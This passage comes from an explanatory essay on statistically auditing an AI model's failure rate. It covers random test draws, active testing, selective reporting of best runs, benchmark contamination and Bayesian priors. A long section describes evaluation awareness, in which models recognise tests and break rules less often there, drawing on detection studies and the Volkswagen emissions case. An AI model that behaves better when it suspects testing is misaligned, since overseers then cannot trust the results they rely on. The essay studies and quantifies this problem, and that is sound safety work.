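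The second experiment tested a real system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. People had already annotated 81 notes under 28 headings, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system matched their annotations 88% of the time, above the required 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across headings, and 11 of the 28 fell short of the requirement. Over 40 runs of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak headings, with a correlation of −0.84 between a heading's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. It again did best with the more flexible bets, and only an auditor who knew in advance where the system was weak did better. Because the system had known flaws, the experiment tested whether audits detect failures but didn't measure how often they raise false alarms.

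### The draw that must stay random

Testers can choose the group freely, but they must draw the input within it at random, with each input's chance matching how common it is in real use. The multiplier of 3 for a failure is fair because an input drawn this way from a group with a pass rate of at least 90% fails at most 10% of the time. An input that the tester picks from the same group may fail every time.

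Suppose again that the assistant fails every disguised medical request and nothing else, so the hypothesis is true for groups with a 5% share. A tester writes three disguised prompts by hand and labels them as medical requests, which make up 10% of use. All three fail, and the wealth reaches 27. The tester announces that a group with at least a 5% share has a pass rate below 90%, but no such group exists. Three hand-picked failures don't show how common such failures are. The same mistake can favour the developer, since forty easy prompts hand-picked from a group that the assistant often fails would produce a pass.

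The first experiment could not have revealed this problem, because in its sound version every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, which made picking individual questions harmless. The adaptive auditor usually chose the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing at random from a group of weak ones. On real inputs, where some always fail and others never do, that could raise the false-alarm rate.

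Prompts written by a program are still drawn at random, but from the program's distribution instead of real use. Zhou and colleagues advise auditors to describe their results in terms of that distribution. A failing group found this way may be smaller than ε in real use, and a finding of no failing groups applies only to the program's version of what users send. When a person writes a single prompt, there is no distribution to describe.

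The company's staff can use their judgement and still keep the draw random. If they suspect problems in long conversations about children, they can search the logs for such conversations, check that the matches make up at least a share ε of use, and use a random number generator to choose which one to test.

### Estimating an average from chosen inputs

*Active testing* also uses earlier results to choose the next input, but it is meant to estimate an average, such as the failure rate over a fixed pool of requests. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Active Testing* (2021) for cases where inputs are plentiful but verdicts take a lot of time or money to obtain. A second model, the surrogate, predicts which inputs the system will probably get wrong, and the tester draws those more often. A plain average would then usually make the system look worse than it is, so the tester records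 the probability of each draw and uses it to weight the result.

For a pool of $N$ inputs and $M$ planned tests, let $\pi_m$ be the probability with which the tester drew the $m$-th input from those remaining. Its weight is

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,\pi_m}-1\right).$$

If every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, the weight is 1. With 100 tests from a pool of 10,000, a first input drawn at ten times the even rate gets a weight of 0.11, and one drawn at a tenth of that rate gets 9.9. These are importance weights, adjusted because the tester doesn't put inputs back into the pool. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate, whatever probabilities the tester sets, as long as every remaining input has some chance of being drawn. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) ensures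 that every input has a chance by mixing in a small share of uniformly random draws.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for language models by using a small surrogate model and not retraining it between tests. On four text-classification tasks, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A tester would get roughly the same reduction by running 1.5 times as many random tests.

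The method did badly in one case, where a large model served as the surrogate for a similar one on a set of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model appeared most badly wrong, 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate's predictions on these reviews were probably confident, like the tested model's, so the reviews had a low probability of selection. When one was selected, its large error therefore received a large weight.

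A rare failure that the surrogate doesn't predict would have the same effect. If the surrogate predicts with high confidence that the assistant never recommends a dose in reply to an ordinary request, it will rarely select ordinary requests. Most runs will then miss a rare failure among those requests and give too low an estimate, while an occasional run will find one and give a far higher estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, because it would be correct on average over many runs, but the company will do only one run.

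The weights don't make it safe to stop at a convenient moment either. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines adaptive choice of questions with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with a stated probability, so that a tester can stop at any point. The company could use this method to choose requests adaptively, stop when it likes and still estimate an average, provided that its staff draw the requests from a pool with recorded probabilities. A prompt made up during testing has no such probability, so it can't be included in the estimate.

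## What if the developer selects the inputs or results that look best?

The methods so far assume that a tester counts every result. A developer can instead run several sets of tests and publish the one with the fewest failures. Even if the published inputs are random and the verdicts are correct, the usual confidence bound will be wrong because it doesn't account for the unpublished runs.

### Ten runs and one report

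An assistant that fails on 1% of requests passes 300 random tests only 4.9% of the time, which is why one clean set of that size excludes a 1% failure rate. Now suppose the company draws ten separate sets of 300 and shows the best one. Each set contains at least one failure with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, so the company has at least one clean set to show with probability

$$1-\left(1-0.99^{300}\right)^{10}=39.5\%.$$

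With 60 sets, the probability of getting at least one clean set is 95%. Smaller sets are more likely to be clean, so with ten sets of 100 tests, the probability is 99%.

A customer who knows how many sets the company ran can correct for the selection. If the best of ten sets of 300 has no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.74% instead of 0.99%. Each set would need 525 tests instead of 299 to exclude a rate of 1%. Using all the results would be much better. Ten sets would typically contain about 30 failures in 3,000 tests, which puts the failure rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%.

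The same problem arises when a developer tries several graders or several readings of a rule and reports the most favourable.

### Selection without bad intent

Even a developer that never hides a bad run may fix the failures it finds and rerun the same tests, which are then much weaker evidence. If an assistant fails 5 of 100 disguised prompts and is retrained, it will pass the rerun even if it learned only to refuse those five prompts. A hundred new prompts would expose this, because an assistant that still failed 5% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of passing them all.

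Rerunning only the failed prompts is worse, because the result improves even if the repair did nothing. An assistant that fails a given prompt one time in five will usually pass it the next time.

Training on material that resembles the tests has a similar effect on a larger scale. Developers collect training text from the web, where published test questions and answers also end up. The failure probability $f(x)$ may then decrease for the test inputs but stay much the same for other inputs.

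Developers also use test sets to choose between versions of a system. Suppose the company trains 20 versions that all fail on 5% of disguised requests, tries each on the same 200 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. If the versions fail independently, the winner will fail on about 2.4% of the prompts on average. Choosing this way does no harm in itself, but the company needs new prompts to measure the winner's failure rate.

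In practice, the bias is often smaller. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, so their scores differ less by chance. If all 20 versions failed on the same ten prompts, they would tie, and choosing among them would add no bias.

### Evidence from public benchmarks

The best-documented case of selective submission is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. (Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

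To see how much scores could differ by chance alone, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

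That is an estimate of what selection could do, because the scores of Meta's private versions aren't public. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, the published scores did not describe any single model that a customer could use.

There is also direct evidence that test questions get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models (models before any training as assistants) can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks when these are not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowers some models' scores and changes the ranking. Training on material similar to a test can also raise scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a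 model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Other checks have found little or no effect. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private halves, finds a correlation of about 0.97 between 47 model configurations' scores on the two halves. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models did slightly worse on the 30 public questions than on the 112 secret ones, although the paper cautions that this is not a test of contamination. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with those on benchmarks they don't. It finds no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them selectively. But it counts a benchmark as reported if any leading developer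 has ever published a score on it, so the comparison could easily miss one company's choices.

Research on reused test sets is also mixed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulates deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The attacker sometimes ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, and this happened more often when the feedback covered several criteria at once. The paper leaves open whether ordinary development would cause the same problem.

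Nearly all of this evidence is about ability rather than safety rules. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated the prompts of an existing safety benchmark and found that models scored lower on the new ones on average, with the largest drops among the more compliant models. Those models may have learned to handle the old prompts in particular. But the new prompts may instead be harder in themselves, and the scores of models that already failed most of the old prompts could not fall as far.

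Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has selected the inputs or results that look best. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result.

### Learning from the best result

A selected result can still be informative, sometimes more so than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with an evaluator who sees the best of $k$ results. Both know how their result was chosen. Each result is the true quality plus random noise, and the evaluator uses it to decide, for example, whether to approve a drug.

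Suppose an assistant's true compliance rate is 90%, and the company runs sets of 900 random tests. Each set's compliance rate then has a standard error of one percentage point, and its distribution is close to normal. The rate in the best set will usually be too high, but an evaluator who knows how many sets the company ran can subtract the average excess. The table gives the result in percentage points.

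| Sets run | Average excess of the best set | Standard error after subtracting it | Standard error if all sets are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The corrected best of ten is more accurate than one random set because the highest of many normal draws varies less than a single draw. It is still much less accurate than the average of all ten.

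Whether selection helps the evaluator depends on the upper tail of the noise. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the noise is at most $x$, the best of $k$ has distribution $F(x)^k$. For the Gumbel distribution, which also appeared in the forecasts of rare failures, this is the same distribution shifted up by $\log k$, so the evaluator can subtract $\log k$ and be no better or worse off than with a random result. Selection helps if $\log(-\log F)$ is concave, which means that the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel, as normal noise does. It harms if $\log(-\log F)$ is convex, as with exponential noise, because very high results are then more common and the best of many varies more.

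Di Tillio and colleagues also show that when results are hard to examine, an evaluator can gain by letting the researcher pick which ones to present. The researcher then has a reason to collect more data. If the data is easy enough to collect and the noise is normally distributed, the single best result becomes very informative.

All of this requires the evaluator to know $k$. A 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen) analyses a case with normally distributed noise in which $k$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. This uncertainty makes the evaluator worse off, but the selected result is often still more useful than a random one, unless the evaluator was already strongly inclined to accept. With more uncertainty, the advantage can disappear. Customers, for example, usually don't know whether a company ran one set or a hundred. If the standard error of a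 single set is one point, the right correction to the company's compliance rate is zero for one set and 2.5 points for a hundred.

An evaluator who doesn't suspect selection will accept too often, though this isn't always harmful. If the noise is symmetric, the developer reports the better of two results, and the evaluator was undecided beforehand, the harm from extra wrong acceptances exactly cancels the benefit of fewer wrong rejections. As the number of hidden runs grows, an unsuspecting evaluator accepts almost everything.

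### Selected passes and failures

The normal case is a reasonable guide when each set contains many failures, but a poor one when failures are rare, because the count can't fall below zero and many sets tie for best. Di Tillio and colleagues note that their assumptions don't hold for binary noise.

Suppose a good assistant fails on 0.1% of requests and a bad one on 1%. In a single set of 300 random tests, the good assistant has no failures 74% of the time and the bad one 4.9% of the time, so a set with no failures multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 15. If the developer runs ten such sets and shows only the best, the good assistant almost always has at least one set with no failures, and the bad one has one 39.5% of the time. Being shown a set with no failures then multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

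On the other hand, a failure in the best of ten sets is very strong evidence against the assistant, since a good one would produce that result only about once in 700,000 attempts. Selection therefore makes passes weaker evidence and failures stronger evidence. This helps an evaluator who would accept the assistant unless the evidence against it were strong, and hurts one who needs strong evidence in its favour. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) finds the same at these two extremes in a model where a researcher privately runs two experiments and reports the better one. Between the extremes, selection can help or hurt the evaluator. A hospital deciding whether to trust an assistant never to recommend a dose should require strong evidence, so selection would probably hurt it.

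### A laboratory test

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested whether people make the right correction. They mention a real case in which a company running energy-saving programmes chose the first ten trial sites. The savings there were much larger than at the next 101 sites, even though the samples were large.

Their game has two bins, each containing 50 balls of one colour, red or blue with equal probability. A red ball is worth one point and a blue ball nothing. The evaluator sees one bin, then takes either the combined value of both bins or a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher chooses which bin to show and earns money only if the evaluator takes the bins. In the first half of the experiment, the researcher chooses without knowing the colour of either bin. In the second half, the researcher first learns the colour of one bin, and can then show that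 bin if it is red or the other bin if it is blue.

With this selection, the evaluator sees red 75% of the time instead of 50%. The two bins are worth an average of 67 points instead of 75 after red, and nothing instead of 25 after blue. An evaluator with a fixed sum of 70 should therefore take the bins after red in the first half but refuse them in the second. One with a fixed sum of 10 should take them after blue in the first half but refuse them in the second.

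The 18 people playing researcher followed the predicted strategy 84% of the time. The 18 evaluators facing them adjusted much less than they should have. With 70 points at stake, they took the bins after red 51% of the time in the first half and 46% in the second. With 10 points at stake, they took them after blue 60% of the time in the first half and 43% in the second. Neither change was statistically significant. Another 18 evaluators played against a computer that always followed the strategy, and they adjusted more, from 65% to 46% after red and from 88% to 37% after blue. Uncertainty about what the researcher would do may therefore explain part of why the first group adjusted too little.

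Selection raised the researchers' estimated success rate from 59% to 65% when the evaluator's fixed sum was 40 and from 29% to 34% when it was 70, but made no difference when it was 10. Across both groups, evaluators gained two or three points from selection when the sum was 10 or 40 and lost about 1.6 points when it was 70. Every session began with the blind half, so practice may explain some of the changes.

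### Silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that hiding results should backfire. Suppose five companies have measured their assistants' failure rates as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. If none publishes, customers assume each company has the average rate, 1.72%. The three best companies look better if they publish, so they do. Customers now assume that the two silent companies average 3.5%, so the company with 2% publishes too. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers correctly conclude that its rate is 5%. Economists call this unravelling.

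If it worked for test runs, a company with ten sets of results would publish all ten, because customers would assume the worst about any that were missing. The argument needs several conditions:

- Customers know that the company has the results.
- The company can stay silent but can't lie, or customers can check what it publishes.
- Publishing costs little and reveals nothing that the company needs to keep secret.
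- Customers notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

Hidden test runs usually break the first condition. Suppose five more companies, whose failure rates also average 1.72%, have never tested their assistants, and customers can't tell them apart from a company hiding a result. If the company with a 5% failure rate stays silent, customers will now assume its rate is about 2.3%. A company that publishes one good run and hides nine is even safer, because it doesn't look silent. The last condition is also doubtful, since many of Degan and colleagues' evaluators took the bins after bad news that should have made them refuse.

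### What each remedy removes

No single remedy deals with every kind of selection.

| Remedy | Hidden bad runs | Training or repair on the tests | Easy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Removed if nobody can run unregistered tests | Not removed | Not removed, but visible if the inputs are public |
| Reporting every run | Removed | Not removed | Not removed |
| Secret held-out inputs | Not removed | Removed while they stay secret | Depends on who chose them |
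| Inputs drawn by an outside party | Not removed if the developer can withdraw | Removed if drawn after training ends | Removed if drawn at random from real use |

Registration fixes the number of tests, the pass mark and the stopping rule before anyone sees results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publicly register at least an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. But a plan doesn't bind anyone by itself. AusClinBench's makers set the threshold for the leading model at 90% in their July 2026 plan, then raised it to 95% in September, after they knew the results. They disclose the change, which made the threshold harder to reach, but a developer could just as easily lower one. A developer could also try the tests privately and register only those the system passes.

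Reporting every run prevents a developer from showing only its best results, if someone can confirm that the list is complete. A leaderboard can confirm this because it runs the comparisons itself. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including scores for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A company that tests on its own computers can leave runs out unless an auditor has access to its records or the law requires it to report them. Full reporting also doesn't show whether the system was trained on the test prompts.

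Keeping inputs secret prevents such training, but testing a model on them can reveal them to its developer. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that runs its model on its own servers can collect every Arena prompt the model answers. Secrecy also requires trusting whoever holds the inputs. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, kept the partnership secret until it announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement not to train on the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that closed tests restrict access and depend on their owners' continued goodwill.

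A secret test set can be reused on several versions of a system if its holder reveals little about the results. Suppose the holder tells the company only whether each version passed every test. Until one passes, the company learns only that the earlier versions failed, so it can't tailor the next one to particular prompts. If the holder allows ten versions and wants at most a 5% chance of passing any version with a failure rate of 1% or more, the set needs 528 random tests, compared with 299 for a single version. If the holder also reveals which prompts failed, the company can fix those individually, and this guarantee no longer holds.

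Having an outsider draw the inputs at random is an old way to settle a dispute between interested parties. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a challenge by the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont, published in 1662, to rivals who believed in bloodletting. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 patients by casting lots, each treat half, and compare the number of deaths, with 300 florins at stake. For the assistant, the outsider would need the complete logs, because a company that supplies only part of them is still choosing the inputs. The company would also have to submit the version it will release and agree beforehand that the outsider will publish the result, so that it can't hire ten outsiders and show customers only the best report.

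## What if the system behaves differently when tested?

An outsider who draws requests at random from the complete logs removes every selection effect in the inputs. The results can still mislead if the assistant can distinguish tests from real use and breaks its rule less often in tests. Most of the methods discussed so far assume that $f(x)$, the probability of failure on input $x$, is the same in tests and real use.

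In real use, a parent might ask whether 5 ml is all right for a 14-kilo child in the middle of a rambling chat about a fever, but in the test the question comes alone, with an instruction to put the final answer on the last line. The assistant might state a dose when the parent asks but refuse when the tester does. Reweighting can't correct this, because both versions of the question belong to the same stratum.

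The assistant can tell a test from real use only by its input, so something in the text must differ. The difference may be a file name or a turn of phrase unrelated to medicine, and a tester who matches test requests to real ones by subject will miss it. Researchers call a system's recognition that it is probably being tested *evaluation awareness*.

### Two failure rates

Suppose the system recognises a share $d$ of the tests. It fails at rate $a$ on those and at rate $b$ on the rest, and both groups contain the same mix of requests. The observed failure rate is then

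$$r = da + (1-d)\,b.$$

The system may also mistake a share $e$ of real requests for tests. If the test requests otherwise match real use, the real failure rate is $ea+(1-e)b$, which is close to $b$ when $e$ is small. Subtracting it from the observed rate gives the error:

$$r-R_P=(d-e)(a-b).$$

The tests mislead only if the system recognises tests more often than it mistakes real requests for them, *and* behaves differently when it does.

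As $d$ approaches 1, the term $(1-d)b$ vanishes and the results contain no information about $b$. The table shows what 1,000 tests without a failure would establish.

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper confidence bound on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

If the system recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, about ten are informative, and passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. (The bound rises to 30% if the number of unrecognised tests is random, with an average of ten.) Excluding a 1% failure rate would take 299 tests that the system doesn't recognise, which means running about 29,900 in total.

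Failures are hard to interpret too. Twelve failures in 1,000 tests could come from a system that fails 1.2% of the time everywhere, or from one that failed only two of the 990 tests it recognised as tests and all ten that it didn't.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In one well-documented case, Volkswagen sold diesel cars until 2015 with software that recognised the standard laboratory emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. In the notation above, $d$ was close to 1, $a$ close to 0 and $b$ close to 1, so the cars would have kept passing however many laboratory tests were run. Road measurements exposed the problem, and in 2016 the European Commission made portable measuring equipment part of the approval process for new types of light vehicle.

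Some cars without such software also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, because a standard test cycle doesn't reproduce ordinary driving. A gap between test and road emissions therefore doesn't prove that a car has software that detects the test.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently when tested, but a language model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. More generally, black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, can miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger if no test contains the trigger.

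### How recognisable are the tests?

In a study published in July 2026, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from six kinds of conventional test and from real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model then classified each transcript as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified were largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

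GPT-5.2 mentioned tests much less often in its own reasoning. It did so in 1.2% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests (which check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating) and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues found no mentions in the ability tests. None of the six kinds of test used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations and are probably harder to recognise as tests.

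Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that Needham's team gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Li and colleagues revised the method and tried it on 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest.

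### Why detection is not a change in behaviour

None of these figures is $d$, because the detector read a finished transcript and answered a direct question about it, while the model that produced the transcript was doing a task and nobody asked it whether the task was real. Li and colleagues therefore treat detection on request as an upper bound on awareness. They add that this assumes the detector answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

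How often a model remarks in its reasoning that it is being tested gives a rough lower bound on $d$. For the alignment tests with the most such remarks, $d$ could be anywhere from about 27% to nearly 100%. With 1,000 clean tests, the upper confidence bound on $b$ would be 0.4% if $d$ were 27%, and too high to be useful if $d$ were close to 100%.

Detection rates are evidence about $d-e$ but not about $a-b$, so even an exact value of $d$ would not show how detection affects behaviour. An assistant could recognise every test and still treat the requests exactly as it would treat real ones, just as a driver may notice a speed camera while already keeping to the limit.

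The lower bound can also fall without any drop in how often a model recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for Opus 4.5, but it was better at identifying tests when asked afterwards. It may have been recognising tests just as often but not writing it down.

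The value of $d$ also changes between versions. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the rate of such remarks roughly doubled between two versions of an open model whose only difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

Looking inside the model doesn't yet settle whether it behaves differently when tested, either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal in each of six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. But the signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

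Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put § in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activations, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. Without knowing which tests the model recognised as tests, a tester can't compute $a$ and $b$ separately.

### Experiments on behaviour

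Researchers can try to measure $a-b$ by keeping a request the same and changing what surrounds it. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it announced that the situation was real. So the models were, if anything, slightly more careful when told the situation was real than when told about a grader. Perhaps any such announcement makes a model more cautious. Results also varied a lot between models, and calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

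The company could run a similar experiment by adding a test cue to a random half of its logged requests. Suppose the cue raises the recognition rate from 5% to 95% and lowers the failure rate from 1.5% to 0.5%. Solving the two equations gives $a=0.44\%$ and $b=1.56\%$. This calculation assumes that the cue affects behaviour only by making the assistant recognise a test, which Nayan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. The company would also need to know the two recognition rates.

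A more direct method is to suppress a model's internal awareness of being tested and see whether the model fails more often. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, show why the results can mislead. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level of activity nearly eliminated mentions of testing in every model they tried.

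In one of these models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the disappearance of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. The same neurons also directly make refusal more likely, and preserving that effect undid about half of the fall. Suppressing them therefore weakens refusal itself, so a developer who takes the failure rate after suppression as $b$ may overestimate $b$.

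A model's behaviour can also depend on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examines Qwen3-32B's reasoning about risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of ability than when it described one as a test of safety. Inserting such thoughts into the reasoning changed the model's behaviour in the same direction, so the link is at least partly causal. The experiment doesn't compare either kind of suspicion with behaviour in real use, so it leaves open whether $a$ is above or below $b$. It could be above, because an assistant might answer a question about doses because it takes the question for part of a pharmacy exam. The tests would then make the assistant look worse than it is.

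Other results conflict. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Recognising a test clearly changes behaviour in some models and tests, but developers can't reliably predict the size or direction of the effect in one case from another, so they have no standard correction to apply. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because its output so often referred to being in a test.

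### Realistic inputs

If a developer can't measure $a-b$, it can try to bring $d$ closer to $e$. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a tool that AISI built for this purpose, which simulates realistic deployment environments. Reducing recognition from 99% to 50% would cut the upper bound on $b$ from 26% to 0.6% for the same 1,000 clean tests.

However, a system may recognise a test by its implausible task rather than by its surface detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness in a set of workplace scenarios depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. For example, a convincing imitation of a pharmacy's website won't help if nobody would ask the test question there.

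The developer also has to check that the tests look realistic, usually with a detector. A detector's failure to tell the tests from real use is reassuring only if the system is no better at telling them apart. Otherwise the developer has to assume that recognising a test doesn't change how the system behaves. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) openly makes one such assumption, that a system which passes up an apparent chance to do harm isn't doing so to look aligned. Realistic inputs that staff write are also still chosen inputs, so they are subject to selection effects.

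### Replayed traffic

Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues at once. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 detected a test when asked, remarked on a test, or reasoned about how someone oversees it. On all three measures of awareness, its replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

The error formula shows why this is enough to be useful. Suppose the detector's rates were the true values of $d$ and $e$, and that it classed as many as 14% of replays as tests, 2.6 times its rate for real conversations. If a system never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise fails 1% of the time, its real failure rate would be 0.95%. Replays would give an estimate of 0.86%, while conventional tests that the system recognises 99% of the time would give 0.01%.

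A replay still contains the older model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real transcript seemed to other models depended partly on which model had written it, and that regenerating the last few messages didn't remove this effect. They didn't study whether models can recognise replays, but these traces might help a model do so. An agent may also notice that another model is simulating its tools. Similar recognition rates don't remove the other limits of replays, such as very rare failures and new uses, and some of OpenAI's forecasts were far off.

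### Monitoring after release

A sample of the released system's real conversations directly measures its failure rate in use. If the assistant mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the sample includes the effect of those mistakes. But users have already received any failures the sample finds, which may be too late for a rare and dangerous failure, such as recommending a fatal dose.

The grader's verdicts still contain errors. Williams and colleagues add that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning, which may be less legible or absent in future models. A month in which no violations are found is also evidence only about that version of the system and that month's users.

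When monitoring finds more failures than the tests did, the developer has to work out why, as regulators did with cars that polluted more on the road than in tests. OpenAI's second replay, which uses conversations with the new model, separates the effect of changes in traffic from other causes. But the remaining factor, $C/B$, would combine any effect of faults in the test software with any effect of the model behaving better because it recognised the replay.

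## How should prior evidence enter the calculation?

If 1,000 random requests produce no failures, the company can state an upper confidence bound of 0.3%, but not the probability that the true failure rate is below it. To calculate that probability, someone has to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, called the prior, before seeing the results. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results to give updated probabilities, called the posterior. Other evidence, such as how earlier versions behaved after release, can enter the calculation through the prior.

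### Updating a failure rate

Let $r$ be the failure rate in real use, and suppose the tests are random. The usual choice of prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $r^{\alpha-1}(1-r)^{\beta-1}$. The probability of $k$ failures in $n$ tests is proportional to $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Beta}(\alpha+k,\;\beta+n-k).$$

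The prior therefore acts roughly like α earlier failures and β earlier passes.

Statisticians who want to assume little often use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates as equally likely, or the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. If a system passes all 1,000 tests, 95% of the posterior probability lies below a failure rate of 0.30% with the uniform prior and below 0.19% with the Jeffreys prior. If it had failed 12 of the 1,000, that 95% limit would be about 1.9% with either prior.

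The prior matters most when failures are few, because a run with no failures barely changes the odds between two very low failure rates. After 1,000 passes, the odds between a failure rate of one in 10,000 and one in a million are almost the same as the prior odds.

Neither prior is neutral. Before any tests, the uniform prior gives a 1% chance that the failure rate is below 1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 6%. Few developers would be that pessimistic about an assistant they were about to release. But a more favourable prior can influence the result more than the tests do. Beta(1, 3000) followed by 1,000 passes gives an upper limit of 0.075% on the failure rate, and three quarters of the passes behind that figure come from the prior.

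Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, recommend also calculating the chance that a system gets through its next $m$ tasks without a failure, which is closer to how engineers define reliability. With the uniform prior and 1,000 passes, that chance is

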